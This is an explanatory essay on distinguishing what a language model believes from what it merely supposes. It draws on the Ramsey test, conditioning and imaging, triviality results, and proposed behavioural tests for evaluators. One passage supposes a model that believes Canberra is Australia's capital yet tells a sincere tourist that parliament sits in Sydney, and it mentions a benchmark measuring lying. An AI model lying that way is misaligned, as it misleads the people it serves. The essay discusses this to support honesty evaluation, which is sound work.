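# Telling what a language model believes apart from what it merely supposes

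## What belief and supposition are, and why a prompt blurs them

A large language model is a computer program that continues a given text. When it produces a false sentence, it may have the facts wrong, or someone may have asked it to go along with a falsehood for a while. Philosophers call a person's attitude belief in the first case and supposition in the second, and they have argued for most of a century about how the two work. Whether any of that helps with language models is still an open question. This matters in practice because nobody can say that a speaker lied without some idea of what the speaker believes.

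A model that answers "Canberra" whenever a user asks for the capital of Australia may still answer "Sydney" when the user types, "Suppose Sydney is the capital of Australia. Where does parliament sit?" The model could arrive at that same answer in several ways. It may now believe that Sydney is the capital. It may still believe that Canberra is the capital and reason from the supposition only for this question. It may produce the answer the instruction seemed to want without inferring anything. Or it may be speaking as a character who thinks Sydney is the capital.

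### Belief, supposition and their neighbours

To believe a claim is to take it to be true. This is roughly the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), and it covers many things people aren't thinking about at the moment, such as that they have a head. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe a role for belief that many philosophers and cognitive scientists accept. Evidence produces and changes beliefs. Beliefs lead people to act in ways that would get them what they want if the beliefs were true. Believers also take the claim as given in any reasoning where it is relevant. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella, expects the washing to be wet and warns a friend on the phone, so the belief affects more than the conversation in which it came up.

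No single act proves a belief, though. Someone who expects rain but likes getting wet may leave the umbrella at home, and a Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges wrong in 1937 had good reason not to say so. Philosophers also disagree about what makes someone a believer. Representationalists require a stored inner representation that plays the right role, while dispositionalists require only the right pattern of actual and potential behaviour. The disagreement carries over to machines. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both internal representations and dispositions to act. Researchers who want to know what a model believes either look inside it or ask it many questions.

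A supposition guides reasoning much as a belief does, but only for a limited stretch and without commitment outside it. *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition*, by the philosopher Swanson, describes the standard analysis, on which a person who supposes something temporarily adds it to what she accepts, then reasons as she would if she believed it. Proof by contradiction is a clear example. A mathematician who wants to show that √2 is not a fraction begins by supposing that it is one, p/q in lowest terms. Squaring gives p² = 2q², so p is even and can be written as 2k. Then q² = 2k², so q is even too, and the fraction was not in lowest terms. Her argument depends on the supposition, though she never believes it. The stretch of reasoning in which the supposition is in force is its scope. At the end she discharges it, which means she stops supposing it and keeps only the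 conditional conclusion that if √2 is a fraction, a contradiction follows. She can then conclude that √2 is not a fraction. Her supposition was false, but that is no reason to criticize her for making it. Robert Stalnaker, whom Swanson quotes, treats this as a mark of supposition.

"It's raining but I don't believe it" is absurd to assert or believe, yet anyone can suppose it, for instance to work out that they would leave the umbrella behind and get soaked. Swanson explains this by saying that a person who supposes something also knows that she is supposing it, and keeps that knowledge separate from the content of the supposition. So "suppose it's raining" is a different request from "suppose it's raining and you believe it is", and "suppose Sydney is the capital" does not ask anyone to imagine being convinced that it is.

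Swanson leaves out suppositions that contradict what a person already accepts, because it is hard to say what should happen to the other things they accept. The Sydney case is one of these. A careful reasoner could suppose that Sydney is the capital and still keep Australia's parliament in Canberra, since the Dutch parliament sits in The Hague although the capital is Amsterdam. Under the Ramsey test, the best-known rule for such cases, you accept "if A, then C" exactly when you would accept C after adding A to your beliefs and adjusting them as little as needed.

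Acceptance for a practical purpose lasts longer than a supposition and guides action. A defence lawyer who privately doubts her client's alibi may still plan the whole case around its being true, choosing witnesses and turning down a plea deal accordingly. Unlike the mathematician, she acts on the claim, but she would not bet her own money on it as a believer would. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that this sort of acceptance guides practical reasoning alongside belief, and that it is neither mere supposition nor mere pretence. A person can also believe something without accepting it in this sense. She may be sure that a ladder is stable and still refuse to rely on it until she has checked, because so much depends on it. (Stalnaker uses "accept" more broadly, for treating a claim as true for any reason, which includes belief and supposition.) Bratman's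 narrower notion has a counterpart in software. A company that instructs its chatbot to treat every customer as an adult is asking it to accept that they are adults, whether or not it believes so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) uses "pretence" only for what people do, not for the state of mind they do it in. An actor who says "I have done the deed" as Macbeth doesn't believe it. Unlike the mathematician, he doesn't have to work out what follows from it either, because Shakespeare has already written the next line. Pretence without a script does need inference. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, children held an imaginary tea party with empty cups. When an experimenter tipped one over, the children treated that cup as empty and the other as still full. Philosophers call this mirroring, because consequences inside the game follow those of the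 real world. The children did not expect the table to be wet, which philosophers call quarantining. Quarantining is imperfect even in adults. Someone who imagines a tiger in the kitchen may hesitate at the door. So if a false claim has a small effect outside a game, in a person or in a model, that does not by itself make it a belief.

Assertion is also an act, in which a speaker claims that something is the case. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* takes up an influential view that the speaker, by doing so, commits to the claim's truth. The words "I have done the deed" are an assertion from a witness in court but not from an actor on stage. Grammar doesn't show whether a speaker is asserting something, and it can also mislead within a single sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* illustrates a point of Gottlob Frege's with "If it is raining, there will be umbrella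 salesmen in the street". Whoever says this asserts the whole conditional but leaves open whether it is raining. Similarly, a model may say "Parliament sits in Sydney" with no "if" in the sentence, but if it is still following a user's request to suppose that Sydney is the capital, it has asserted only that parliament sits there if Sydney is the capital.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and these then stay fixed in ordinary use. A model's learned knowledge is what it can supply from its weights without help from the prompt, such as the name of Australia's capital. The context is all the text the model has to work from when it produces the next word, including the user's message, the conversation so far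 and any instructions from the company running the service. The model uses its weights and the context to compute a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every "token", which may be a piece of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the context and runs the calculation again. After "The capital of Australia is", a well-trained model puts nearly all the probability on "Canberra". Adding a supposition before that sentence can shift the probabilities a lot without any change to the weights.

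The model produces large arrays of intermediate numbers, called internal activations, as it computes those probabilities. A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict from these activations whether a statement is true or false. They hope it detects whether the model itself treats the statement as true, regardless of what the model goes on to write.

A model fresh from this training is a predictor, and predicting what people write takes some understanding of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a model has to track what each of them believes and wants. The three researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, call such simulated characters personas. Developers then train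 the model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies. The model becomes good at following instructions, including instructions to suppose something. The researchers think this further training mostly refines one persona, the Assistant, and that the underlying machinery remains a predictor. They are unsure how complete this picture is. If it is right, a user is talking "not to the AI itself but to a character", as a plainer summary by Anthropic puts it.

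This makes "does the model believe it?" ambiguous. Marks and colleagues are willing to discuss the Assistant's beliefs, as a reader discusses Linda's, but warn that attributing beliefs to the language model itself may be fraught.

### Everything is conditional on something

A person's confidence in C, written P(C), is at least in principle distinct from her confidence in C given A, written P(C | A). The Sydney question seems to be about the second. But a language model only ever computes P(next word | context), and the plain question "What is the capital of Australia?" is also a context. It implies that somebody wants a factual answer, in English, probably from a helpful assistant. Without that context, there is no answer to examine. So there is no obvious way to measure the model's unconditional confidence, P(C), and compare it with P(C | A).

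The model conditions on the fact that certain words have appeared, not on their being true. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" might turn up in a novel, a list of common mistakes or a schoolchild's homework, and a good predictor should continue each of these differently. If the text goes on to say where parliament sits, the probability the model gives to "Sydney" therefore depends both on where parliament would sit if the claim were true and on what sort of document this is and who is writing it.

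One natural view is that a belief is whatever persists across contexts. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in a quiz, a travel plan and a translation exercise, and names Sydney only when told to suppose it, then Canberra is its belief and Sydney is a supposition. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures lying separately from inaccuracy, relies on this idea by crediting a model with a belief when its answers agree across related questions. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, set a stricter condition. They asked whether an observer can predict a model's responses to new prompts from a single hidden quantity, inferred from the model's outputs and interpreted as a degree of belief. They found this description useful for highly capable models, and predictability broadly rose with capability.

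However, persistence comes in degrees. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7% shift in the stated beliefs of OpenAI's GPT-5 after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. It also reports a 27.2% shift for xAI's Grok 4 on political issues after the model read texts from the opposing side. People waver on those topics too, and beliefs about capital cities may well be more stable. Beliefs should also respond to evidence. If the context contained a credible report that Australia had moved its capital last month, a model should not keep answering "Canberra". The reply therefore needs a way to distinguish evidence in the context from a mere request to play along.

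The opposite reply is that there is no belief beneath the contexts. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, propose describing what chatbots do as role-play, so that we can use everyday words such as "believes" without crediting the model with human characteristics it lacks. Taken to its limit, this makes even "Canberra" a line spoken by a character, the helpful assistant. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, assigns "quasi-beliefs" to virtual entities tied to particular conversation threads, rather than to the abstract model. On that view, the context is part of what makes the believer, rather than something that hides it. Whether such characters have minds is a further dispute. Jonathan Birch holds that they are projections in the user's mind, and Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and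 the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue against him.

The two replies may not differ much in everyday use. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats the assistant as a privileged persona, stable enough to re-identify from one conversation to the next, whereas an older view of models as simulators treated all characters as ephemeral. If the same character answers nearly every question, its beliefs will persist across nearly every context, and Canberra is the belief on both replies. The replies differ when the model plays another character. In an example from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), a model plays Aristotle and denies that the Earth orbits the Sun. Either the model has one belief about the Earth and is performing, or two characters disagree about it.

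The difference matters for judging honesty. Marsili (2017), in *You don't say!*, defines a lie as an insincere assertion, and the usual definitions also depend on what the speaker believes. If the model still believes that Canberra is the capital and says "Parliament sits in Sydney" while going along with the user's supposition, it has not lied. If the prompt has convinced it, it is sincere but wrong. If it believes that Canberra is the capital and says the same sentence to a tourist who sincerely asked, it has lied. An evaluator who sees only the sentence could not tell which case applies. On the view that the model has no underlying belief that holds across contexts, the evaluator would also have to decide whose lie it was.

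## The Ramsey test and the logic of supposing

To judge whether a model has merely gone along with a false claim, an evaluator needs to know which conclusions should follow and which old beliefs should survive when someone goes along with a claim. Philosophers have worked on this question for people since 1929, when Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, wrote a footnote about how people argue over conditionals, sentences of the form "if A, then C".

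### Ramsey's footnote and Stalnaker's rule

In a footnote that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* quotes at length, Ramsey pictured two people arguing over "If p, will q?" when neither knows whether p is true. He wrote that they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and then debating q, and he also described them as fixing their degrees of belief in q given p. But if someone is already certain that p is false, Ramsey thought, the question can only be about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. Anyone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia is in this position when a user says "suppose it's Sydney".

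Ramsey also doubted that conditionals state facts at all. *New Surprises for the Ramsey Test* (Willer, 2010) recounts Ramsey's example of a man who refuses a piece of cake because he thinks it would make him ill, while his friends think it wouldn't. Afterwards everybody agrees that he didn't eat the cake and that he isn't ill, but they still disagree about whether he would have been ill if he had eaten it. Ramsey concluded that a conditional is a rule for making judgements, and that accepting one means adopting the rule.

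In 1968 Robert Stalnaker extended Ramsey's idea to every case, including those where you believe that A is false. To judge "if A, then C", you hypothetically add A to your beliefs, make whatever adjustments you need to stay consistent without giving up A, and then see whether C is true. Lindström and Rabinowicz write in *The Ramsey Test Revisited* that philosophers had mostly ignored Ramsey's footnote until 1968.

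The difficult part is adjusting the other beliefs to fit the supposition. Someone who adds "Sydney is the capital" has to drop "Canberra is the capital". She also believes that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra and that it sits in the capital, and she can't keep both. Stalnaker's rule doesn't settle which of the two she should give up. The Ramsey test therefore needs a theory of how beliefs should change before it gives an answer.

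### Swanson's problem

The standard analysis treats supposition as temporary acceptance. Swanson finds versions of it in Stalnaker, Bas van Fraassen and James Joyce, and arguably in Ramsey. Joyce, for example, treats supposition as a provisional change of belief, in which a person accepts a claim for a time and changes her other opinions as little as possible to accommodate it.

Swanson's problem for the standard analysis involves a woman who says to herself, "Suppose it's raining and I don't accept that it's raining." He uses "accept" in Stalnaker's broad sense, which covers suppositions as well as beliefs. On the standard analysis, she now accepts that she does not accept that it's raining. But she is treating it as true for the sake of argument that it's raining, and people generally know when they are supposing something, so she also accepts that she *does* accept that it's raining. Those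 two claims contradict each other, even though her supposition was consistent.

Swanson solves this by separating things that she accepts for unrelated reasons. She accepts "it's raining" and "I don't accept that it's raining" in order to reason from them. She accepts "I accept that it's raining" only because she has noticed what she is doing, so she doesn't reason from it. She can still use her older beliefs, such as that umbrellas keep people dry, because reasoning from suppositions is one of the many purposes she holds them for. He borrows the idea from Stalnaker, whose example was a historian who accepts every statement in his narrative for the sake of a coherent story, while believing that some of them are probably wrong.

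A supposition can't be completely isolated from everything else, because then nobody could draw any conclusion from it beyond its own words.

### Two ways to suppose that Oswald is innocent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* credits the philosopher Ernest Adams with a pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. The first is "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", and the second, which is about what might have happened instead, is "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". The encyclopedia points out that you can accept the first sentence and reject the second. Kennedy certainly died of gunshot wounds, so if Oswald didn't shoot him, someone else did. But you would accept the second sentence only if you believed there was a back-up assassin.

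Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2021), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, distinguish two kinds of supposing. When you suppose A indicatively, you change your opinions as you would if you learned that A is true. When you suppose A subjunctively, you ask how things would be if something had made A true, whether or not you knew about it. The usual mathematical model for indicative supposition is conditioning, and for subjunctive supposition it is imaging, a rule that David Lewis introduced in 1976.

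Suppose you give a probability of 0.98 to Oswald having killed Kennedy, 0.015 to someone else having done it, and 0.005 to nobody having done it. Conditioning on "not Oswald" rules out the first possibility and rescales the other two so that they sum to 1, using the formula P(C | A) = P(A and C) / P(A). Those two had a total probability of 0.02, so the probability that someone else did it becomes 0.015 / 0.02 = 0.75.

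Imaging keeps the 0.98 and moves the probability of each possibility in which A is false to the nearest possibility in which A is true. If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, the least dramatic change to history would be that he missed or stayed at home and Kennedy left Dallas alive, so the whole 0.98 goes to "nobody did".

| Who killed Kennedy? | Before | After conditioning | After imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
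| Oswald | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone else | 0.015 | 0.75 | 0.015 |
| Nobody | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.985 |

Conditioning and imaging are both minimal changes, but in different senses, which Eva and colleagues take from Lewis. Conditioning keeps the proportions among the remaining possibilities, so "someone else" is still three times as likely as "nobody". Imaging changes those proportions but moves probability no further than it has to.

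The imaging column depends on a judgement about which possibilities are nearest. Someone could agree with all three starting numbers but think that Oswald's 0.98 includes 0.30 for scenarios in which a second gunman stood ready. Imaging would then move that 0.30 to "someone else", for a total of 0.315. Conditioning would still give "someone else" 0.75.

Both kinds of supposing have counterparts for yes-or-no belief. You might know that exactly one of two windows is open, but not which. If you learn that the left one is open, you conclude that the right one is shut. If you instead ask what would be the case if somebody had come and opened the left one, the right one might be open too. Theorists call the first kind of change revision and the second update. The best-known rules for revision are called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Eva and colleagues show that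 revision corresponds to conditioning and update to imaging. Isaac Levi was highly critical of AGM as a theory of how people should change their minds, but he thought it fared better as a theory of supposing for the sake of argument.

Grammar doesn't reliably show which kind of supposing someone has in mind. Lindström and Rabinowicz discuss a sentence from the linguist V. H. Dudman, "If Oswald does not kill Kennedy, then no one else will". It looks indicative, but when spoken before the shooting it makes the same claim as "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, no one else would have" spoken afterward.

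"Suppose Sydney is the capital of Australia" is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who takes it indicatively imagines finding out that the atlases are wrong. She may well still conclude that parliament is in Canberra, because too many people have seen it there. Someone who takes it subjunctively imagines that the founders had picked Sydney, and concludes that parliament would be there too. Either answer can come from competent supposing, so an evaluator who marks one of them as a failure to suppose has probably chosen the other reading.

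### Why "if A, then C" is hard to treat as one more belief

Lewis proved in 1976 that we can't, in general, treat confidence in a conditional as the probability of an ordinary proposition. For example, a person may be 75% confident that someone else killed Kennedy if Oswald didn't, but we can't assume that 0.75 is the probability she gives to a proposition that the conditional expresses.

Suppose that for any A and C there is a proposition, written A > C, whose probability always equals P(C | A). "Always" has to include the probabilities you would have after learning something new. Now take any A that is compatible both with C and with not-C. *The Logic of Conditionals* gives the proof in four lines:

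1. P(A > C) = P(A > C | C) × P(C) + P(A > C | not-C) × P(not-C), by the ordinary rules of probability.
2. P(A > C | C) = P(C | A and C) = 1, because once you have learned C, supposing A as well leaves C certain.
3. P(A > C | not-C) = P(C | A and not-C) = 0, for the matching reason.
4. So P(A > C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C) = P(C).

Line 4 implies that supposing A never changes the probability of C, which is absurd. The probability that a fair die landed on six, given that it landed on an even number, is 1/3, but line 4 would make it 1/6.

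Alan Hájek found an even simpler obstacle, which doesn't involve learning. If three possibilities, a, b and c, are equally likely, then the probability of a given a or b is 1/2. But every proposition built from them has a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so none can be the conditional "if a or b, then a", whose probability is supposed to be 1/2.

Adams's reply is that conditionals aren't true or false, and P(C | A) only measures how acceptable they are. Another is to keep the proposition and give up the equation. Stalnaker counts A > C as true when C holds in the nearest possibility where A does, and Lewis showed that the probability of this proposition is the one you get by imaging. This probability can differ widely from P(C | A). In an example of Dorothy Edgington's, you draw one straw from a pile that has 90 straws of 10 cm, one of 11 cm and nine of 20 cm, and consider how likely it is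 that if the straw is longer than 10 cm, it's shorter than 15 cm. Conditioning gives 1/10, since only one of the ten longer straws is shorter than 15 cm. Imaging gives 91/100, because the nearest way for a 10 cm straw to be longer is for it to be 11 cm, so all 90 of those straws count along with the 11 cm one.

Lewis eventually preferred the view that "If A, then C" is true whenever A is false or C is true, but that people should assert it only when P(C | A) is high. It's also not so clear that ordinary speakers follow the equation. Sikorski (2022), in *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals*, argues that recent experiments undermine many of the results that seemed to support it.

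In 1986, Gärdenfors found a similar clash that doesn't involve probabilities. It is between the Ramsey test and three rules for revising beliefs. If you revise your beliefs by A, you end up believing A (Success). If your beliefs and A are each consistent, your revised beliefs are consistent too (Consistency). If A is compatible with what you already believe, you keep all your old beliefs (Preservation). Gärdenfors proved that if conditionals count as beliefs, nobody can follow all three rules and the Ramsey test, except in trivial cases where there are very few possibilities to have beliefs about.

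Lindström and Rabinowicz prove it with an example about Swedish weather, retold here with three people. Anna believes it's raining in Uppsala and has no opinion about the weather in Lund. Bo believes it's snowing in Lund and has no opinion about the weather in Uppsala. Clara believes everything Anna believes and everything Bo believes. Each of them then supposes that it isn't both raining in Uppsala and snowing in Lund.

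This is compatible with everything Anna believes, so by Preservation she still accepts that it's raining in Uppsala when she supposes it. By the Ramsey test she therefore believes "if not both, then it's raining in Uppsala". By the same reasoning, Bo believes "if not both, then it's snowing in Lund". Clara shares all their beliefs, so she believes both conditionals. By the Ramsey test in the other direction, when she supposes "not both" she has to accept that it's raining in Uppsala, that it's snowing in Lund, and that they aren't both happening, which violates Consistency.

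Clara should obviously give up the rain or the snow. Philosophers have argued for decades over how to let her do so, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they have not reached a consensus.

Some blame Preservation. A district attorney who believes a suspect is guilty may find evidence that is compatible with his guilt but makes it much less likely, and she may reasonably stop believing he is guilty. Preservation therefore often fails if belief means high probability. Conditioning guarantees it if belief means certainty, because conditioning never lowers a probability of 1, but very few beliefs are certain. (Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief, discussed in the next section, reconciles high probability with the AGM rules.) Preservation also fails for update. In the windows example, your belief that exactly one was open was compatible with the left one being open,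 but you lost it anyway. Several logicians have concluded that the Ramsey test is fine and belongs with update instead of revision.

Others weaken the test. Ramsey's own version, which covers only people who are in doubt about A, is compatible with Preservation. Lindström and Rabinowicz suggest a stricter one, on which Anna may accept "if not both, then rain in Uppsala" only if her belief in the rain would survive the supposition no matter what she had learned beforehand. Clara, who has learned about both towns, must give up her belief in either the rain or the snow under that supposition, so either Anna or Bo cannot accept their conditional. That may seem harsh, because that person was reasoning sensibly from the information they had.

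Levi avoids the problem by treating conditionals as assessments of what would be possible from the standpoint of a changed set of beliefs, rather than as beliefs themselves. On this view, Clara takes over Anna's and Bo's beliefs about the weather but has to make her own assessments. Lindström and Rabinowicz point out that the view has trouble with conditionals inside conditionals, such as "If this watch will break if I dive with it, the shop has cheated me", where an assessment seems to serve as a supposition.

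Lindström and Rabinowicz also describe a way to treat conditionals as propositions, by letting the proposition depend on the speaker. Someone who knows that the composer Bizet was French, but knows nothing about Verdi, can truly say "If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Verdi was French". Someone who knows only that Verdi was Italian can truly say "If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Bizet was Italian". If meaning depends on the speaker in this way, Anna's conditional means something different when Clara says it, so Clara doesn't inherit it. This also blocks Lewis's proof, because learning C may change which proposition "if A, then C" expresses.

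For subjunctive supposition, we can treat conditionals as ordinary beliefs, because update, imaging and Stalnaker's proposition are consistent with one another. For indicative supposition, we can do so only if we let the proposition shift with the believer or give up the link with conditional probability. It seems simpler to agree with Edgington (1986) that to believe "If A, B" is to believe B "within the scope of the supposition" that A. A person can then be 75% confident that someone else did it, on the supposition that Oswald didn't, without being 75% confident of any proposition. The same may be true of a language model, which is a reason for care when researchers apply truth probes to sentences of the form "Given x, P".

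### If my partner is cheating me, I don't believe it

Richmond Thomason came up with sentences that make it hard to keep thinking of supposing A as a short-lived version of believing A. One is "If my business partner is cheating me, I'll never realize that he is."

A shop owner thinks there is a 10% chance that her partner is cheating her, and that he is clever enough to hide it from her nine times out of ten. She gives a probability of 0.09 to his cheating without her believing it, and 0.01 to his cheating with her believing it. If she supposes that he is cheating, she should therefore be 0.09 / 0.10 = 90% confident that she doesn't believe it. But if she came to believe that he was cheating, she would hardly conclude that she didn't believe it. Supposing that he is cheating and believing it lead her to opposite conclusions about whether she believes it.

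In *Ramsey + Moore = God*, Chalmers and Hájek use this to show what goes wrong if you take the Ramsey test to be about belief. On that reading, you accept "if p, then q" when you would accept q if you were to accept p. Anyone rational who accepts p will also accept "I believe p", since "p, but I don't believe it" is absurd. So you should accept "if p, then I believe p" for every p, which makes you omniscient. You should also accept "if I believe p, then p", which makes you infallible. They note that the problem disappears if the test is about conditional probability, as in Ramsey's remark about degrees of belief. The shop owner then gives "I believe it" only a 10% chance on the supposition that he is cheating.

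Lewis (1986), in a postscript to *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, explains why a conditional probability can differ from the probability you would have after learning the condition. His example is "If Reagan works for the KGB, I'll never believe it", because a KGB able to install a president could surely control the news as well. If you learned that Reagan works for the KGB, you would also learn that you had found out, but you can suppose that he does without supposing that you have found out.

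Stalnaker gave much the same reply, saying that when you suppose A, you should reason from A and what you infer from it, and ignore anything else you would learn while learning A. Swanson derives this from his compartments, because the shop owner was never reasoning from her awareness that she is treating her partner as a cheat.

Willer concludes, more radically, that the state you are in when you suppose something need not be a state of belief. Levi had held that supposing A temporarily puts you in exactly the state of belief you would be in if you added A to your beliefs for good. Otherwise, he thought, it would be a mystery why supposing things helps anyone decide what to do. Willer objects that if the shop owner accepts Thomason's conditional, then by the Ramsey test she accepts "I don't believe he's cheating" once she has supposed that he is. If this were a state of belief, a reflective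 person in it would also accept "I believe he's cheating", and so would contradict herself.

In Willer's own model, a reasoner has two sets of possibilities, one for what she is assuming and one for what she believes. Supposing that her partner is cheating removes the possibilities in which he is honest from the first set only. The sentence "I believe he's cheating" depends on the second set, which hasn't changed, so she can accept that she doesn't believe he's cheating. If she comes to believe that he is, the smaller first set replaces the second, and she can no longer use Thomason's conditional. This also answers Levi's worry, because supposing is useful if she can later carry the information over to her beliefs, even though the two states are different.

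Willer thinks the cases also refute modus ponens, the rule that C follows from "if A, then C" and A. A man accepts "If Sally is deceiving me, I don't believe it". Willer holds that a rational person must also reject "Sally is deceiving me and I don't believe it", because accepting it would be absurd. With modus ponens, the man could then prove that Sally isn't deceiving him. That proof looks terrible, but I don't think modus ponens is the problem.

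The weak step is the claim that he must reject the absurd-sounding sentence. Accepting it would be odd, but the sentence describes exactly what he is worried about, so a modest person should leave open whether it is true.

*Against the Ramsey Test* (2004) offers a different kind of case. Someone is about to toss a coin you have never seen. If it came down heads five times in a row, you would suspect it was biased and expect a sixth head. Yet you don't now think "if five heads, then six". Conditional probability can account for much of this, so the case seems less convincing than Thomason's, which separate supposing from learning even for someone who handles probabilities perfectly. If you think one such coin in a hundred has two heads and the rest are fair, five heads should raise your probability for a sixth from about 0.5 to about 0.62, whether you suppose them or see them.

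The shop owner's two attitudes disagree about what she herself believes, but they agree about most other things, such as whether money is missing from the till. A language model could likewise accept "If Australia has moved its capital since my training ended, I don't believe it has", but it could not sensibly go on accepting the second half after coming to believe the first. Most of the questions that an evaluator wants to ask, however, are about Australia rather than about the model's own beliefs. On such questions, the clearer difference between believing and supposing is in behaviour. Cantwell observes in *Indicative conditionals* that we expect someone who believes A to act as if A is true, but we don't expect this of someone who only assumes it.

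### What the test takes for granted

The Ramsey test takes a set of beliefs and a rule for adjusting them, and gives the conclusions a reasoner should reach under a supposition. An evaluator who already knew what a model believed could use the test to check whether the model was reasoning competently from a supposition.

With a model, though, the stock of beliefs is what we are trying to find out. The two speakers in the Bizet and Verdi example make the same supposition and reach different conclusions because they started with different knowledge. Their answers give some hint of what they knew, but the hint is often weak, and in the Oswald case it leaves out the most important belief, whether Oswald did it. The 0.75 came entirely from the ratio between 0.015 and 0.005. Someone who starts at 0.02 for Oswald, 0.735 for another killer and 0.245 for nobody also arrives at 0.75 after conditioning.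 The two people give the same answer once they suppose that Oswald didn't do it, even though one is nearly sure that he did and the other is nearly sure that he didn't.

Subjunctive supposition separates them better. If the nearest alternative to Oswald's guilt is again that nobody killed Kennedy, imaging leaves the first person's probability for "someone else" at 0.015 and the second's at 0.735. But to infer what each person believed from those answers, an evaluator would need to know which possibilities that person treats as nearest and whether they took the request subjunctively.

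## Tests that should separate belief from supposition

People with opposite beliefs can reach the same conclusion once they suppose the same thing, so a model's conclusions inside a supposition reveal little about its beliefs. A researcher can learn more by ending the supposition and asking again, asking about something outside its scope, giving the model a task in which the claim matters, or introducing evidence. The theory predicts that a believer and a supposer will behave differently in each case.

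The table lists six tests, where p stands for the claim being tested, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". No single test is decisive, because every result has other possible explanations.

| Test | Prediction for belief | Prediction for supposition | What else could produce the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge: end the exercise, then ask about p | The model still answers that p | It returns to its earlier answer but still accepts "if p, then C" | Leftover text about p keeps the answer likely, or the model gives whatever answer the user now seems to want |
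| Scope: ask something the supposition doesn't cover | p affects that answer too | p affects only answers inside the scope | The user left the boundary vague, or the model believes p but fails to apply it |
| Action: set a real task that depends on p | The model acts on p | It acts on what it believed before | The model treats the task as part of the exercise, or accepts p for practical purposes |
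| Evidence: show evidence against p, and separately just ask the model to drop it | p yields to the evidence but not to the bare request | p yields to the request but not to the evidence | The model treats confident wording as evidence, or evidence as a request |
| "p, and I do not believe p": see whether the model will go along with both halves | It accepts p and reports believing it | It accepts p for the exercise and reports not believing it | Training to deny having beliefs, or a persona whose "I" has different beliefs |
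| Varied conditions: ask about p in many settings | p survives wherever there is no good evidence against it | p survives only where the supposition is in force | A memorised phrase or a constant persona produces the same answer everywhere |

### Ending the supposition and stepping outside it

In the discharge test, a researcher first asks the model for Australia's capital. She then tells it to suppose that the capital is Sydney and asks where foreign embassies would be. Finally, she says the exercise is over and asks for the capital again. A model that was only supposing should go back to "Canberra". It should also agree that if Sydney were the capital, the embassies would probably be there, because that conditional holds even after the supposition is discharged. Asking about the conditional is useful because a model that had lost track of the exercise would also answer "Canberra".

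All of this has to happen in one conversation, because a new conversation erases everything the model picked up in the old one, including anything it sincerely came to believe. A model that had read a convincing report that the capital had moved to Sydney would answer "Canberra" again in the next chat, just as a model that had only supposed the move would.

If the model still answers "Sydney" at the end, that may be weak evidence about what it believes, because the context now contains several sentences about Sydney as the capital, and those alone can make the word more likely. The researcher could check by putting the same sentences into an extract from a novel and seeing whether the model still answers "Sydney" as often. "Canberra" is not conclusive either, because "the exercise is over" is one more instruction, and a model might follow it by giving the answer it expects the user to want.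 The researcher could instead move on to an unrelated task without saying that the exercise is over, but then it's less clear that the supposition has ended.

The scope test checks whether a model confines a supposition to the task that calls for it while the supposition is still in force. A user might ask for the opening scene of a story in which Sydney is the capital of Australia, along with a note for a daughter who has a geography test tomorrow and keeps forgetting Australia's capital. A model that is only supposing will write "Sydney" in the scene and "Canberra" in the note, while one that believes Sydney is the capital will write "Sydney" in both. People don't keep supposition and belief perfectly separate, so an occasional slip in the note should be treated as only weak evidence of belief.

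A model can also believe a claim but use it in only some contexts. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, mention philosophers who think that beliefs are fragmented, with different contexts bringing out different fragments. For example, a man may know that his sister is a vegetarian and still book her birthday dinner at a steakhouse. He didn't use his belief when he chose the restaurant, but we wouldn't say that he had only been supposing it.

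### Acting on the claim, and giving it up

Economists and decision theorists often find out what people believe by offering bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if P is true than win a dollar if Q is true presumably thinks P is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that nobody can pay a language model its winnings, and that it's unclear whether a model would care about money.

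Tasks are a better option now that models work as agents, with web browsers and other tools. After asking a model to suppose that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a researcher could have it book a flight for a diplomat with an appointment at parliament. A flight to Canberra would suggest that the model had not applied the supposition to the booking. A flight to Sydney would be harder to interpret, because the model might have taken the booking as part of the exercise. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is natural to describe what coding agents do over many steps in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, but they note that an agent's goals come from the user's prompt. It can therefore be hard to tell whether an agent did something because of what it believes or because someone asked.

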